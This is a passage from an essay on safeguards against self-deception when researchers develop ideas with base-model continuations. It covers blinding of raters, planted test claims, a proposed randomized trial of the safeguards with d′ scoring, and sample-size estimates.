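4. Send a plain note to a fresh model, and a note with the opposite claim to another instance (15 minutes).
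5. Write down how likely the idea seems now, and what changed the figure (10 minutes).

If the curator changed the figure only because of generated text, they should go back to the original. They have good reason to keep the new figure if it is based on an argument they have checked themselves or a result they looked up because a continuation suggested it.

Whether either version is worth the time it takes depends on how much time a false idea would waste. Suppose that 95% of new ideas are false and that the minimum version stops 30% of the false ones. It would then stop a false idea in about 28 out of 100 projects, so it would save more time than it takes if pursuing a false idea would waste more than about four and a half hours. If the fuller version stops 60%, the extra 15 hours are worthwhile when a false idea would waste more than about 53 hours.

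By this estimate, someone deciding how to spend an afternoon needs no formal checks. The minimum version suits a blog post or a few days' work, and the fuller version suits a paper, a grant application or anything that other people will build on. But the 30% and 60% are guesses, and the estimate doesn't account for true ideas that the checks wrongly stop. If 5% of ideas are true and the checks stop a fifth of those, one project in 100 loses a true idea. If such an idea is worth 1,000 hours of work, the average additional loss is ten hours per project.

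### Keeping a team's output readable

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which twelve researchers, in three teams, had 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. The teams generated material faster than they could evaluate it together, and members' private sessions with the AI made it harder to share an understanding of the work. All three teams used AI, so the pilot can't show how much of this would have happened without it.

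*TRACE* (2026), a set of principles for research teams, recommends dividing work into bounded units and letting human attention set the pace. A Loom team could do this by limiting how many continuations it generates each week for anything it plans to cite. If its raters each have 90 minutes a week and can mark 180 continuations in that time, the limit would be 180. Members could still generate as many as they like for exploration.

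### Where the safeguards conflict

A log can unblind people who aren't supposed to know the claim. It contains the prompts, the curator's choices and the reasons for them, any of which would show a rater what the curator hoped to find. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues has a similar weakness. The reviewers didn't know which workflow had produced each study, but only the restricted workflow could end with a documented refusal to publish, so any record of a refusal would have identified that workflow.

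The curator can avoid this by exporting two files: shuffled continuations with scrambled names for the raters, and the full log for the auditor alone. Forensic laboratories have a similar problem, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers a worksheet for managing what examiners see. *Biased and Biasing* recommends sequential unmasking, which the auditor can also use by marking a sample of continuations before reading the curator's reasons.

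The auditor's first marks should stay on record unchanged, and the auditor could report any later changes separately. An online experiment, *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, used a similar procedure. Participants read autopsy findings from gunshot deaths either before or after background information suggesting suicide or homicide. They gave an opinion after each part and couldn't change the first one.

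Freezing a prompt conflicts with trying rival framings. A researcher who thinks of a better opposing opening halfway through a registered test can't add it without changing the test. Growing the opposing trees before registering the test avoids most of this conflict, but the researcher may still want to know whether the planned prompts and labels will work.

*Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* suggests trying the analysis on scrambled data first, ideally scrambled by an independent person. In the invented project, a colleague could generate 20 continuations from each prompt, remove the prompts and mix the continuations. The researcher could then check whether the labels "fewer", "not fewer" and "unclear" cover what the model writes, without learning which prompt produced more of each. These 40 continuations shouldn't count towards the test.

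Blinding can also make it safer to change a frozen plan. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychology study, the analyst had to depart from the registered plan after finding an inconsistency in it. The data were still blinded, so the result couldn't have influenced the change, and the team continued to treat the analysis as confirmatory. They still treated it as confirmatory after correcting a coding error once the blind was lifted. Treating an analysis as confirmatory after a correction like that is harder to accept in general, although they describe the error as unambiguous.

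### Signs that the checks have become a ritual

A team can keep filling in forms long after the forms have stopped affecting its work. The clearest sign is a run of projects in which no check changed a conclusion. Suppose half of a team's ideas are false and its checks catch 40% of those. Each project then has a 20% chance of a changed conclusion. The chance of seeing no changed conclusions is about 11% over ten projects and about 1% over twenty.

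Smaller warning signs appear sooner. Every reason in the log may be "better prose", the opposing tree may stop after three branch points, or the same friend may do every audit. The team may also look for mistakes only when a result is disappointing.

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, measured this last habit in 1,065 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants analysed data in which the number 99 stood for a missing test score. Anyone who forgot to remove the 99s got a false result, and a random draw determined whether it first matched what earlier studies had led them to expect. Applicants were 20% more likely to notice the mistake when the result was unexpected. A team that checks only disappointing results will therefore keep more of the errors that support its ideas.

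The most direct way to test whether checks still work is to plant something for them to catch. According to LIGO, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which search for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to the data in 2010. The other scientists knew that this might happen. They estimated that noise would produce such a signal only once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish. They then opened an envelope and learned that the signal was fake. In a talk for LIGO (2017), a participant explained that one benefit of this practice was that the possibility of a fake gave scientists a reason to doubt the signal, whatever they believed about it.

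A research group could agree to let a colleague occasionally plant a claim whose truth only the colleague knows, perhaps from an unpublished experiment. LIGO's fake signal tested whether the scientists could find a realistic signal, so approving the paper counted as success. Curators also need to be tested on whether they reject false claims. The colleague should plant both true and false claims, because a group that rejects everything would pass a test with only false ones.

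The group shouldn't expect a perfect score. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal planted nine major errors in each of three papers. Its reviewers found an average of 2.6. One missed claim is therefore weak evidence that the group is doing the checks mechanically, but five misses in a row would be a good reason to change the checks.

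### A trial of the five safeguards

Experimenters could also use planted claims in the trial that nobody has run. Curators would develop claims that the experimenters know to be true or false, using one safeguard, all five or none, and the experimenters would measure how confident the curators became in them.

A trial of the safeguards could borrow from some existing experiments. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave them seven hours to check published social science papers. The organisers knew of coding errors in some of the papers but hadn't disclosed them. Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, compared with 0.74 for teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 0.23 for teams that let it lead. The AI teams used models from 2024, so the results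 are weak evidence about today's AI, but the trial could copy the use of undisclosed errors, the fixed time limit and the collection of every chat log.

The claims should come from finished but unpublished experiments, so that neither the curators nor the base model can have read the answers. The people running the sessions shouldn't know the answers either. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a similar precaution in a small study of people reproducing published results with and without an AI agent. The person who selected the social science papers knew whether earlier checks had succeeded, but the person reproducing the results did not.

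Each curator would go through these steps:

1. They read two lists of six claims and pick the most convincing claim from each. The lists look alike, but every claim in one is true and every claim in the other is false.
2. They rate their confidence in both claims from 0 to 100.
3. A program randomly assigns them to one of seven groups: no safeguard, one of the five, or all five.
4. They spend 45 minutes developing each claim with the same base model, then another 45 minutes per claim on short versions of their safeguards. Curators with no safeguard keep generating for that time.
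5. They rate both claims again and decide whether they would report each one as probably true.
6. A week later they rate the claims once more, and the experimenters then tell them the answers.

Curators choose their claims before the program assigns them to groups, so every group should start with equally appealing claims. Everyone gets the same amount of time, so that a safeguard doesn't look effective just because its users thought for longer. Payment should depend on how close the final ratings are to the truth, so that curators gain nothing by pretending to be cautious.

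*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* recommends registering the whole plan, including how analysts are assigned to conditions, and giving all analysts the same answers to questions. Both rules would suit this trial, because the researchers' hopes for their favourite safeguard could bias it.

### Counting the true ideas that curators lose

A safeguard can make people reject false claims by making them doubt claims in general. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most of the interventions reduced belief in false claims in the United States and Poland, but they also reduced belief in true ones. In a follow-up in the United States,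 the effects had disappeared after a week, so the trial needs a second rating.

The trial can separate better judgement from general doubt with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means curators accept true and false claims equally often, and a higher d′ means they are better at telling the two apart. The results below are invented.

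| Group | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60% | 75% | 0.42 |
| Safeguard A | 40% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Safeguard B | 40% | 57% | 0.43 |

Both safeguards reduce the acceptance of false claims by 20 points. But curators with safeguard B are no better at telling true from false than curators with no safeguard, and they reject nearly a quarter of the true ideas they would otherwise have accepted. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found something similar with a game designed to teach people to recognise misinformation. Players became more inclined to call posts false, with little or no improvement in telling which ones were.

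### How many curators the trial needs

To detect a fall in the acceptance of false claims from 60% to 40%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

Seven groups would therefore need 665 people. Comparing each of six groups with the one that has no safeguard also increases the risk that at least one safeguard will appear to work by chance. A standard correction for this raises the number to about 146 per group, or just over 1,000 people. Detecting smaller effects requires many more people. For example, detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would require about 385 per group even without the correction.

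It is harder to detect whether a safeguard makes curators reject more true claims. If curators normally accept 75% of true claims, a comparison between two groups of 95 has a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points. A safeguard could therefore lead curators to reject an additional one in ten true claims without the trial detecting it. To rule out a loss that large, each group needs about 295 people.

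A better first trial would have just two groups, one with all five safeguards and one with none. It would need 590 people, fewer than the smallest seven-group version, and could measure both outcomes properly. If the combination worked, later trials could remove one safeguard at a time to find out which ones matter.

The trial should recruit about 700 people to allow for some leaving early, since 16% of one group in the number game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* never gave a final rating. Paying 700 people $30 an hour for three hours each would cost about $63,000, not including pay for selectors and readers. The number game took the typical participant 5.4 minutes and paid $1.10. This difference in time and cost may help explain why researchers have run experiments like the number game but not this trial.

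A pilot with language models as curators would be much cheaper. Jhaveri and colleagues found that prompts designed to counter confirmation bias changed how models tested their guesses, so models might respond to some of the safeguards too. The pilot could reveal overly easy claims and confusing instructions, but it couldn't show how people become attached to an idea. Even the full trial would only partly capture that, because people would spend three hours on a claim from a list rather than weeks on their own theory.
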